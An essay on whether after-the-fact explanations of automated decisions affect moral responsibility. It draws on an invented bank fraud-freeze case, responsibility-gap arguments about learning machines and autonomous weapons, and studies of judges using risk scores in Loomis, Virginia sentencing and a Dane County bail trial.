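# After-the-fact explanation of autonomous decisions and moral responsibility

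## What counts as an autonomous decision, an explanation and responsibility?

A post-hoc explanation is an account, given after the fact, of why an automated system produced an output. Banks, hospitals and armies use systems that act on people directly, and those people often learn the reasons only later, if at all. Whether such an explanation affects moral responsibility is disputed. It might make somebody responsible for the decision, or it might only reveal a responsibility that somebody already had or create a different kind of duty, such as a duty to justify the harm to the person who suffered it.

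In an invented case, a bank runs a fraud model, a program that scores how likely each payment is to be theft. In version A, the model recommends a freeze to an analyst, who looks at the account and either freezes it or lets the payment through. In version B, the model freezes the account at once. A customer tries to pay for medicine at a pharmacy, the payment fails, and she goes home without the medicine. The next day, the bank sends her an explanation saying that the payment was larger than usual for her, came late in the evening, and went to a shop she had never used.

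Version A is an advisory system, meaning that a person can accept, alter or reject its output before it takes effect. Version B is a no-intervention system, because its decision takes effect before any person can review or stop it. Version B is not advisory even though the bank can lift the freeze the next morning, because by then the customer has already gone without her medicine. The company that built the model is its developer, and the bank that uses it is its deployer.

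"Decision" here means only that the model picks one of two outcomes and that the outcome takes effect, whether or not the model deliberates. "Autonomous" can also suggest more than it means here. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) distinguishes weapons that operate without immediate human control, such as a missile that finds its own way to a target, from possible future machines that would act on ends of their own. Version B is autonomous in the same sense as the missile, and a no-intervention system need not be autonomous in any stronger sense.

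### How intervention becomes impossible

The most obvious reason for a machine to decide without a human is speed. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, points to high-frequency trading and anti-missile defences, which have to respond before a human could decide. Sparrow expects the same of air combat, where pilots may have too little time to make decisions on which survival depends. A weapon can also lose contact with its operator if an enemy jams the link or the atmosphere breaks it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) cites a United Nations report on Libya, which says a Kargu-2 drone may have pursued and attacked retreating soldiers with no data link to an operator.

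A machine may make decisions without human supervision for several reasons. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, observes that no human can control sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building in real time, because the controller works too fast and handles too many variables. He adds that supervision is sometimes impossible only "for economic reasons". He also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, intended for places with no experienced pathologist. He says that requiring an expert to check every diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, since nobody would need it if there were enough experts. Sometimes the developer has not built in a way to stop the system.

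These obstacles do not carry equal weight, because some of them result from people's choices. Nobody can shorten the minutes a radio signal needs to reach Mars. But the bank could have held the suspicious payment for ten minutes while an analyst looked at it, hired more analysts, or let the customer confirm the payment by telephone. Intervention in version B is impossible because of a design and a budget that somebody chose. The analyst on duty still cannot stop the freeze, but when no one could intervene, people often had plenty of choices earlier.

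It also differs from a case in which someone could have intervened but did not. Suppose the analyst in version A approves every recommendation without opening the file. The customer suffers the same harm as in version B, but here a person could have prevented it. A person's presence does not settle whether intervention was possible. Coeckelbergh mentions the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which trained pilots at the controls could not intervene in time. An analyst with two seconds per case, or with no authority to overrule the model, is closer to version B than the analyst's formal role suggests.

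Deciding whether to run the model at all is different from stopping a particular freeze. The bank's managers could not have saved this customer's payment on the night, but they chose version B over version A and could have chosen otherwise. Matthias grants something similar in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer who failed to advertise the dangers of a learning lift might be responsible for selling lifts of that type. He calls this a different point from responsibility for what one lift did on one afternoon. Coeckelbergh raises the larger question of whether a society should build systems that leave no room for human agency once they are running.

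### Responsibility: its senses and its conditions

To be causally responsible for something is to play a part in the events that led to it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates this with a scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison that kills her colleagues. She is only causally responsible for the deaths, but if she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would be morally responsible as well. The fraud model is causally responsible for the missed medicine, and the customer could say so without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

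Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, a survey of disputes in the field, divides moral responsibility into three kinds according to the reactions each makes fitting. Attributability concerns a person's character, and the fitting reactions are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns her judgment, and it goes with the question "Why did you do that (instead of this)?" Accountability concerns her regard for other people, and the fitting reactions are gratitude and anger. Shoemaker holds that the three are independent, so a person can be responsible in one way and not in another. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues against him that answerability is the basic relation and that the others are not separate kinds of responsibility. Anyone who hopes to make a bank manager answerable for a freeze without making her responsible in any deeper sense needs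 a view closer to Shoemaker's than to Smith's.

Two of these senses matter most for automated decisions. Blameworthiness is being a fitting target of blame or resentment, which is roughly the negative half of what Shoemaker calls accountability. Answerability, in a slightly wider sense than his, is being someone from whom others can properly demand a justification. Shoemaker ties it to a person's own judgments, but the customer might reasonably demand a justification from a manager who had no hand in the freeze, simply because she now speaks for the bank. It is hard to say whether that demand rests on anything more than her job. To answer for an action, as Hubbs uses the phrase, is to give reasons that at least purport to justify it. The bank's letter does not obviously do that. It lists features of the payment that led to the freeze, but doesn't explain why the bank thought it acceptable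 to cut people off from their money without a check.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or undergo a penalty, and it may not require fault. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, note that a lack of moral fault tends to protect a defendant in criminal cases, whereas civil liability can exist without any fault. So the bank might owe the customer money even if nobody who works there deserves her resentment. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his argument look broader than it is, because compensation can still be owed when nobody is to blame.

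Coeckelbergh takes two conditions for moral responsibility from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The control condition requires that the action originate in the agent or, in modern terms, that she had sufficient control over what happened. The epistemic condition requires that she was not ignorant of what she was doing. Philosophers usually extend this condition to what she could have known, since otherwise people could escape blame by choosing not to find out. Porter and colleagues point out that a person can still deserve blame for negligence if she takes too little care to discover whether her actions will do harm.

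The analyst in version A probably meets both conditions. She can freeze the account or release it, and she knows what a freeze does to a customer, although she may not know why the model recommended one. In version B, nobody at the bank meets either condition for this particular freeze when it happens, because nobody there knows the payment exists.

That leaves indirect responsibility, which is responsibility for an outcome through responsibility for an earlier act or omission that led to it. A drunk driver who can no longer steer, for example, had control when he was deciding whether to drink. In the bank's case, a manager might have cancelled the tests on pharmacy payments to save a week before launch. She would not have controlled the customer's account on the night, but she would have controlled the tests and could have known what they were for. Philosophers call the search for such an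 earlier point tracing. It can succeed only if somebody had enough control and knowledge at that point.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that for a growing class of machines, the search for someone responsible will fail. Ordinarily, he says, the operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, so she takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. This way of assigning responsibility fails for a machine that keeps learning, because it changes its own rules in use and neither party can predict what it will do.

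Matthias gives two versions of an example about a vehicle on Mars. In the first, a technician steers it from Earth. The signal takes twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss as it does with other accidents. In the second, the vehicle steers itself and stores images of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command. The programmer can reply that the method was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the fatal decision drew on facts the vehicle acquired after landing. In such cases, Matthias writes, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. He calls this the responsibility gap. More generally, a responsibility gap exists when a system causes harm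 and no one meets the conditions of moral responsibility for it.

Being unable to intervene in a decision therefore does not by itself create a responsibility gap. If version B ran on one fixed rule, such as freezing any account that sends more than £200 to a new shop after ten at night, nobody could stop a given freeze, but the developer could say in advance exactly which payments would trigger one. Controlling the rule would give the developer a good deal of control over its results. Matthias's argument applies to version B only to the extent that the model has learned patterns nobody wrote down, and it is strongest if the model keeps learning from live payments.

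He also anticipates the reply that developers can predict such machines' behaviour statistically. A figure for how many lifts perform close to their best, he says, is no guarantee against errors and so does not help with responsibility. This seems too quick, because if the bank's managers know that one freeze in fifty falls on an honest customer, they know there will be someone like the woman at the pharmacy, even if they cannot name her. They may have been justified in going ahead, since fraud harms people too, but the error was part of what they chose. That puts them in a rather different position from Matthias's programmer, who was surprised by a hole on Mars.

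Sparrow applied the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft, guided by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and asks whom a court should try. If the programmers disclosed that the weapon could choose wrong targets, those who sent it into battle took on the risk. The programmers' connection to what the weapon does also weakens as it learns and chooses more for itself, much as parents are no longer responsible for children who have left their care. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks the commanding officer cannot be held responsible on the same grounds once a weapon really selects its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it attacks. Punishing the machine would require that it could suffer in a way that people find morally compelling,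 and he sees no prospect of that for the foreseeable future. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but not mature enough to bear full responsibility.

Sparrow concludes from this that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept the requirement but reply that a person of sufficiently high standing could take responsibility for the machine's actions in advance. Sparrow's argument is narrower than its reputation suggests, because he says the autonomous weapons of his day were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A fraud model has no ends of its own either, so by his reasoning the bank that switches it on is in a similar position to an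 officer who orders artillery to fire.

### Reading a model, and explaining it afterwards

Whether anybody could have foreseen the freeze depends partly on how the model stores what it has learned. Matthias contrasts systems built from explicit rules, which a person can inspect and correct at any time, with neural networks, whose learning is spread across a large matrix of numerical weights. Nobody can read these weights like rules, so people run test cases through the network and infer what it has learned from its behaviour.

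Computer scientists have since devised many methods for extracting explanations from such networks, but an explanation of an output is different from a model simple enough to read directly. If version B were a short list of rules, a manager could have found the clause about late payments to new shops before launch and asked how it would affect people buying medicine. This bears directly on the epistemic condition, because the manager could have learned of the problem before anyone was harmed. A post-hoc explanation of a neural network's output is produced only after the freeze. Its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what in fact produced the output, is also a concern. The bank could check its letter against the rule that fired if the system were a list of rules, but a letter explaining a network's decision might plausibly cite late-night shopping when the output depended on something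 else.

### Ground and evidence

A ground of responsibility makes a person responsible, whereas evidence only shows that she is. A log recording that the analyst approved the freeze after two seconds is evidence. If she is blameworthy, the ground is that she approved it without looking, and she would be just as blameworthy if the log had been lost.

The same distinction separates the complaint that no one can tell who is responsible for an automated harm from the complaint that no one is responsible, which people easily confuse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of stepping in chewing gum on the street. Somebody is at fault for dropping it, but the victim will never find out who. The chapter also describes the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, after a series of failures by different people,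 including a crewman who slept while the doors stood open. It was hard to work out who was responsible for what, though several people certainly were responsible. Better evidence helps in both cases, and a post-hoc explanation of the freeze might help in the same way, for instance by leading an investigator to the tests that the manager cancelled. In a responsibility gap, more evidence can only confirm that no one met the conditions for responsibility.

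The distinction holds on either side of a dispute that Shoemaker reports about our reactions to people, such as resentment. On one view, these reactions merely help us detect a responsibility that exists independently of them. On the other, which many draw from P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), a person is responsible because such reactions to her would be appropriate. Responsibility then depends in part on how people respond, which an explanation certainly changes. But the view concerns appropriate responses, and for Strawson resentment is appropriate because of what someone did and the attitude with which she did it. If someone treads on your foot and you learn that she was pushed, your anger goes, but the push would have excused her even if you had never heard of it.

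We can roughly test a claim that an explanation made someone responsible for the freeze. We imagine that everything up to the freeze happened as it did but no explanation followed, and ask whether that person would still be responsible for it. Blame for the explanation itself is a separate matter. A manager who signs a letter she knows to be false is to blame for deceiving the customer, but this doesn't settle who, if anyone, was responsible for the freeze.

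## Why does an explanation help when a person can accept or reject the system's advice?

In version A of the bank's case, an explanation can reach the analyst before she has frozen anything, so it can change what she knows when she acts. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that many advisory systems need explanations for this reason. By responsibility they mean blameworthiness, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

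1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, there should be a person whom she can fittingly blame for it.
2. If a system decides alone, there is often no such person, whereas someone who makes the final decision on the system's advice is at least a candidate.
3. A person is directly responsible for a decision under a given description only if she is in a position to know that the description applies.
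4. When she relies on advice from an opaque system, she is often not in that position unless she has an explanation of the advice.
5. So, for many high-stakes decisions, a person should make the final choice and should have an explanation of the advice when she makes it.

Baum and colleagues defend the first premise partly by appealing to incentives, since a manager who risks blame for a discriminatory decision will probably take more care over it. They also appeal to justice, comparing April, whom a hiring system rejects because she is a Black woman, with Berta, whom a natural disaster has harmed. No human contributed to Berta's misfortune, but many people helped set up the system that harmed April, and it seems wrong that she should have nobody to be angry with. They think it would help if somebody were answerable to her, able to cite the reasons for the decision and regret it, but that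 she should also be able to resent someone. These points establish at most that it would be good if someone were blameworthy, so Baum and colleagues still have to show how anyone could be.

To support the second premise, they argue that developers and managers often can't be blamed for their earlier choices, mainly because they couldn't have foreseen the particular output. The person who makes the final decision does see the recommendation and can reject it. But she is only a candidate for blame, because she may still fail the epistemic condition.

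### Herbert and April

Herbert, a human resources manager, used to make hiring decisions by himself and now receives recommendations from a system. It recommends rejecting April because it is biased against Black women. The system is accredited, so Herbert justifiably believes that it has no such bias, and he rejects her because of the recommendation.

One action can have several descriptions. In the paper's example, someone flips a light switch and, through circumstances she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. Flipping the switch and electrocuting the neighbour are the same action, but she is responsible for it only under the first description. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. He is not to blame for his ignorance either, so he is neither directly nor indirectly responsible for the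 discrimination.

Now suppose Herbert has an explanation of the recommendation. If it lists April's race and gender among the factors that lowered her rank, he can know that rejecting her on that basis is discrimination. Discrimination is harder to recognise when the system relies on proxies, which are facts that seem innocent but correlate with race, such as her university, hobbies and postcode. Herbert might notice that the university is a historically Black one, or wonder why a postcode matters. He could then check how the system rates similar candidates from elsewhere. He may never be certain, but he can know that his decision "may very well be discriminatory".

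Herbert can meet the condition without reading the explanation, because it concerns what he is in a position to know. If he leaves the explanation unopened on his screen, he is like the analyst who approves every freeze without opening the file. Herbert can therefore use an explanation to avoid wronging April, but once he has it, he can no longer plead ignorance if he does wrong her.

The proxy case also makes the fourth premise look less firm. There the explanation gives Herbert only a well-founded suspicion, which the argument treats as enough, or nearly enough. But a manager who has read about biased hiring systems already has some suspicion before he sees any explanation. He might be responsible for taking a known risk with April's application, even if not for knowingly discriminating. The explanation strengthens this suspicion and ties it to her case, which is a difference of degree.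 The argument doesn't settle how much suspicion Herbert needs before he is blameworthy.

### When Herbert and the system disagree

In the second version of the case, Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale and a useful foreign language, and she has worked abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons to keep considering her. The system puts her in the top ten but not in the top three.

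Herbert might be right and the system wrong, perhaps because of a bug or a bias against women of colour. Or the system might have detected something he missed, for example that people with April's combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Without an explanation, he can't tell which is the case. Baum and colleagues say that his choice is therefore arbitrary, whether he keeps her or drops her. He can't base it on his own goals. Even if he secretly wanted to harm the company by hiring badly, he wouldn't know which choice would do it.

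This leads them to a dilemma for unexplained advice. If Herbert and the system agree, or if his own reasons are conclusive, the advice changes nothing and the company gains nothing from it. If Herbert and the system disagree and his reasons are not conclusive, the advice could improve his decision, but it also leaves him unable to know what he is doing under the descriptions that matter, so he is not directly responsible.

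The dilemma is weaker than it looks. If the system agrees with Herbert, he has more reason for confidence, at least if it doesn't repeat his mistakes. If it disagrees without explanation, he might still go back to the file and find a date he misread. And people are often responsible for choices they make without knowing which option is better. A doctor with two conflicting test results may have to guess, but she can still be to blame for guessing carelessly. Herbert does lack the kind of responsibility that requires being in a position to know that he was wronging April or harming his company. Explanation is meant to secure this kind of responsibility, and here the argument seems right.

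### Why explanations should give reasons

Baum and colleagues think that explanations that give reasons would help Herbert more than other kinds. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. A motivating reason is a consideration on which someone acts because she thinks it favours the action. The two can differ. If someone eats spinach because she falsely believes it is a good source of iron, that is her motivating reason even though the belief is false. An explanation of the system's advice should give the system's motivating reasons, since the system may be mistaken and Herbert needs to find out whether it is.

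Herbert can use those reasons to look for two kinds of disagreement with the system. In a disagreement of fact, he and the system have different information. For example, he may have overestimated April's work experience, which he can check against her record. In a disagreement of relation, they have the same information but use it differently in their assessments. In the paper's example, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system no longer counts the degree in April's favour and also counts the bribe against her, as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, who in this example has low moral character, discounts the degree too but counts the bribe in her favour, because it suggests a rich and well-connected family.

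A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the system's output. Herbert might learn from one that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not paid the bribe, but not how the bribe lowered her score. Suppose the system recommends anyone who scores at least 60, and April has 55 points before her degree, which normally adds 10. Because of the bribe, the system could either cancel the degree's 10 points or keep them and deduct 10 points as a penalty. She scores 55 either way and would have scored 65 without the bribe, so the same counterfactual is true in both cases. Herbert may agree with cancelling the degree but disagree with the penalty, so he needs to know which one the system applied, and he can't tell from the counterfactual.

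*Critical Engagement*, an article on AI in healthcare, similarly argues that doctors could assess the reasons for a model's judgment as they would a colleague's and revise their own view accordingly.

### Could reliability statistics do the same work?

Herbert might not need to know why the system ranked April low if he knew how often it was right. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses several writers who hold that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation, even in high-risk work. One of them, London, points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work. He says some patients' diseases would go undiagnosed if hospitals preferred explainable systems to more accurate ones.

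Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a track record can sometimes settle a disagreement. Suppose Herbert judges 70 per cent of borderline applicants correctly, the system judges 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. When they disagree over whether to keep an applicant, exactly one of them is right. The system is right and Herbert wrong in 24 per cent of all cases (0.8 × 0.3), and the reverse holds in 14 per cent (0.7 × 0.2). The system is therefore right in 24 of every 38 disagreements, or about 63 per cent, which gives Herbert a non-arbitrary reason to follow it. If their records were equal, the figure would be 50 per cent, and the records would give him no reason to favour either judgment. Such records are also hard to compile in hiring, because a company rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have done.

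Herbert can use even a good record only to decide which assessment to rely on, not to find out whether April's race affected the ranking. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) make a related argument about medicine in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*. They argue that if knowledge requires safety, which means roughly that a belief could not easily have been false, then a doctor who relies on an opaque system lacks knowledge even though she has evidence that the system is reliable.

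A system's success rate may also not apply to the case at hand. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, imagines a system that tells wolf-like dogs from wolves. It has a high reported success rate, but every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow, and the system relies on the background. Someone deciding whether to take an animal home sees only the success rate, so she cannot know that it may not hold for a photograph taken on grass. An explanation that mentioned snow would have warned her.

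Group statistics come closer to what Herbert needs. Buijsman reports Krishnan's point that the distribution of a system's outputs can reveal bias without an explanation of the model. If Herbert knew that the system rejected Black women far more often than similar applicants, he would have much the same suspicion as he gets from a list of proxies. However, Baum and colleagues note that developers often have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, and that overall figures that look fair can hide a bias. So group statistics can replace an explanation in some cases, but probably not in unusual cases where several characteristics combine.

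The two sides also partly answer different questions. London asks whether a hospital may use an opaque system, and better results for patients would be a strong argument for using it. Baum and colleagues ask whether anyone is blameworthy when a decision wrongs somebody, and here a good track record tends to count in Herbert's favour. If he reasonably followed a system that is right 95 times in 100, April has less cause to resent him, but he would have lost that excuse if an explanation had mentioned her race.

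Buijsman challenges the reliability view by its own standard. He argues that a system's accuracy alone does not determine how good the final decisions are, because people ignore good advice and follow bad advice. He cites an experiment in which recruiters did worse with a more accurate system.

### Can a system have motivating reasons?

People normally act for reasons because they care about something and believe something. Sandis, in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes such reasons from mere causes with the example of someone who misses a lecture because she overslept. Oversleeping explains her absence, but it isn't a reason she acted on. A hiring system's use of a postcode might likewise be only a cause.

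Baum and colleagues avoid the problem by using a less demanding notion of a motivating reason. They count a piece of information as the system's motivating reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, even if the system isn't aware of anything. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies that this is not enough. On one family of views, motivating reasons depend on the causes or dispositions behind an action, and Graff finds it unclear how such states in an opaque model could amount to treating something as favouring a decision. On another, a reason explanation shows why the decision seemed good to the decision-maker. This requires the decision-maker to have concerns and beliefs that people can recognise, and Graff argues that opaque models don't meet this condition. He prefers to call the explanations causal and warns that talk of reasons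 could lead users to rely on these systems too much.

Graff may well be right about the word, but Herbert's responsibility doesn't depend on it. If he learns that April's postcode lowered her score, he has grounds for suspicion whether the postcode was the system's reason or merely a cause of the output. The scoring example doesn't need motivating reasons either. Herbert could learn from a causal account that the bribe cancelled the degree's 10 points, or that it took 10 points off, and then decide whether he agreed. He needs to know which facts affected the output and how. He can judge for himself what counts in favour of hiring someone, since that is his job.

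Graff's warning about over-reliance still matters. If the explanation reads like a colleague's considered opinion, Herbert may defer to it when he should check it.

### What if the explanation is false?

Suppose the explanation attributes April's low rank to her thin work experience, when the real cause was her race. Herbert checks, finds that she has slightly less experience than the top three, and rejects her. The explanation hasn't helped him recognize that the recommendation was discriminatory, and in one respect he is worse off, because without it he would at least have known that he had no idea why the system ranked her low. He now has a plausible answer, and if he was entitled to trust it, he also has a better excuse for rejecting her.

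The fourth premise therefore needs an explanation that is faithful in the respects that matter. Baum and colleagues accept this and exclude "confabulations", but they also allow approximations such as LIME, which explains a complicated model's output by building a simpler model that behaves similarly for similar inputs. The simpler model is not the one that ranked April, and how often such substitutes mislead is partly an empirical question. Zerilli sets a looser standard in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, where he holds that an explanation that tracks a system's behaviour will often be enough to assess whether its decision is justified, even if it isn't fully faithful to the system's internal logic.

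Zerilli's standard may suit Herbert better when he is choosing a candidate than when he is checking for bias. If an explanation draws his attention to a true and relevant fact, such as a pattern of early departures, he can weigh that fact in his choice even if it had little to do with the ranking. But to tell whether he is passing on a bias, he has to know what actually lowered April's rank.

### The explanation has to arrive before the decision

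Herbert receives the explanation after the system's recommendation but before he makes his own decision, and the argument depends on this timing. Baum and colleagues require that the person have the explanation "at the time of the decision". Babushkina explains that the timing matters because a decision is not yet an action, so someone who has made up her mind can still change it when new evidence arrives.

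The analyst in version A is in much the same position as Herbert. She sees a pharmacy payment that looks harmless to her and a recommendation to freeze the account. The recommendation may reflect a pattern typical of stolen cards, or merely an unusual purchase. If she learns that it rests on the size of the payment, the late hour and the unfamiliar shop, she can see that a sick customer buying medicine at night would fit all three. She can then let the payment through or telephone the customer. If she freezes the account anyway, without checking, she can know that she may well be keeping an honest person from her medicine, and the customer can fittingly blame her.

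If the analyst gets the same explanation the morning after she freezes the account, she learns what she did, but she didn't know it when she acted. Even before the freeze, an explanation is useless if she has only two seconds per case. Baum and colleagues say that much of their argument also applies to supervisors who don't make each decision but can step in before it takes effect.

They do not extend it to every system. When a self-driving car is about to crash, there may be no time to hand control to a person, let alone explain the situation to her. They think it may be permissible to let such cars decide alone, and to leave the responsibility gap open, if the cars prove clearly safer than human drivers in some settings. They make the same allowance for very low-stakes decisions, such as film recommendations, but not for lethal autonomous weapons, where they think too much is at stake.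 Version B does not obviously qualify for the exemption, because the bank, unlike a car about to hit someone, could have waited.

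## Do judges who use risk scores keep control of the decision?

Herbert and the bank's analyst could be blamed because they can reject a system's recommendations. Whether people in their position decide for themselves in practice is an empirical question. Much of the evidence comes from American courts, where judges see statistical predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend but are free to ignore them.

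### The score in the Loomis case

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to decide whether a judge may use a risk score at sentencing. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge received a report on him that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate pretrial risk, the risk of reoffending in general, and the risk of violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Loomis rated high on all three. The judge told him that the assessment identified him as a high risk to the community, ruled out probation, and imposed two consecutive sentences that included six years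 of confinement in total.

Loomis could see the scores and check a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times the police had arrested him. Neither he nor the judge could see how COMPAS weighed the answers or turned them into a score, because Northpointe treats this as a trade secret. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether the tool was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and could not check whether the scores were accurate. He also objected that the scores described groups of people and took his sex into account.

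The court rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could verify the answers and dispute the scores, that using gender made the tool more accurate, and that a score considered alongside other evidence helps a judge fit the sentence to the person. But it restricted what judges may do with one. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether the community can safely supervise him. She must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report that contains a COMPAS score must warn her that:

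- Northpointe has kept the weighting of the factors secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool uses a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs regular readjustment as populations change;
- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

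These warnings give a judge reason to be cautious about the tool, which could overstate the risk that Black defendants pose, but they don't help her much in telling whether it has done so for the defendant in front of her. She has the same general suspicion that Herbert could get from reading about biased hiring systems, but no explanation that would tie it to a case. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court itself did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Abrahamson would have required judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

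Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that a judge may consider a score but may not rely on it. That distinction is clear enough in principle but hard to apply to this case. At sentencing, the trial judge named the tool among his reasons for ruling out probation. When Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said it would have been the same if the report had never mentioned the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, but he was explaining his decision after the fact and had an interest in defending it. A single case offers no way to check his claim, because researchers can compare decisions made with and without scores only across many cases.

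### How Virginia's judges used their discretion

Virginia's legislature wanted to keep a quarter of the state's nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, partly to free prison beds for violent ones. From July 2002, courts across the state used a points system for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. Defendants got points for such things as age, sex, unemployment and earlier convictions. If the total fell below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative punishment, but the judge made the final decision.

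Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured how the recommendation affected sentences by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were much alike except for the recommendation. In their 2019 working paper, defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer. The recommendation therefore influenced sentences, but judges followed only 44 per cent of the recommendations for diversion, and they diverted 16 per cent of the defendants who were not recommended for it.

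Stevenson and Doleac report a pattern in the judges' departures in their *Online Appendix* (2023). Among defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, those under 23 received sentences nearly a quarter shorter than older defendants. Women's sentences were about an eighth shorter than men's, and Black defendants' sentences were about an eighth longer than those of other defendants.

Judges' leniency towards young people looks like a considered disagreement with the score. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added nine. Youth is a good predictor of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they think young people are less culpable. A judge who held that view had reason to depart from the score where age had pushed it up. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed the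 scores strictly, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, instead of the actual four.

The pattern by race is harder to see as an exercise of judgment. A judge who sentenced Black defendants more harshly made the decision herself. But if she hadn't noticed that she was sentencing them more harshly, she was in something like Herbert's position when he rejected April, except that the bias was her own and she had more opportunity to discover it.

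Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change, using about 64,600 cases. The share of eligible defendants who went to jail or prison rose by about 1 percentage point, sentences lengthened by about 4 per cent, and the share with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 points. None of these estimates is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They conclude in the published paper that the scores brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Judges' leniency towards the young probably explains part of this result. The scores were also weak predictors. A randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

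A judge who ignored such a score lost little information. In a survey that the working paper cites, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the results, and one compared consulting them to going to psychics.

The 44 per cent figure is still an imperfect measure of judges' independence. Many sentences came out of plea agreements, so prosecutors made some of these choices. The rules also made some departures easier than others. A judge had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, and a recommendation for diversion only added diversion to the sentences the guidelines allowed. She could therefore jail a low-risk defendant without giving written reasons, but needed them to divert someone who scored above the cutoff.

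### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a cleaner comparison. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed its interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* At a first hearing, the judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released or may sign a promise instead, known as a signature bond. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge would see the recommendation.

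The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of the 943 cases where the judge did not see it, and in 75.5 per cent of the 948 cases where the judge did. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Most of the agreement in the second group would have occurred anyway, so the 75.5 per cent figure overstates how often the judge deferred. The net change could conceal some cases in which seeing the recommendation led the judge to decide against it, but the result is hard to reconcile with routine rubber-stamping.

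It is harder to tell whether the recommendations improved the decisions, because nobody can observe how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment helps because the two groups contain, on average, the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge grants such bonds to ten more of these people when she sees the recommendations, she must be imposing cash bail on ten fewer of them. Researchers can therefore estimate how much the recommendations change the number of errors she makes, even though they cannot count all the errors in either group. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement. They also estimated that following the formula automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, when assessed by missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on people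 who didn't need it.

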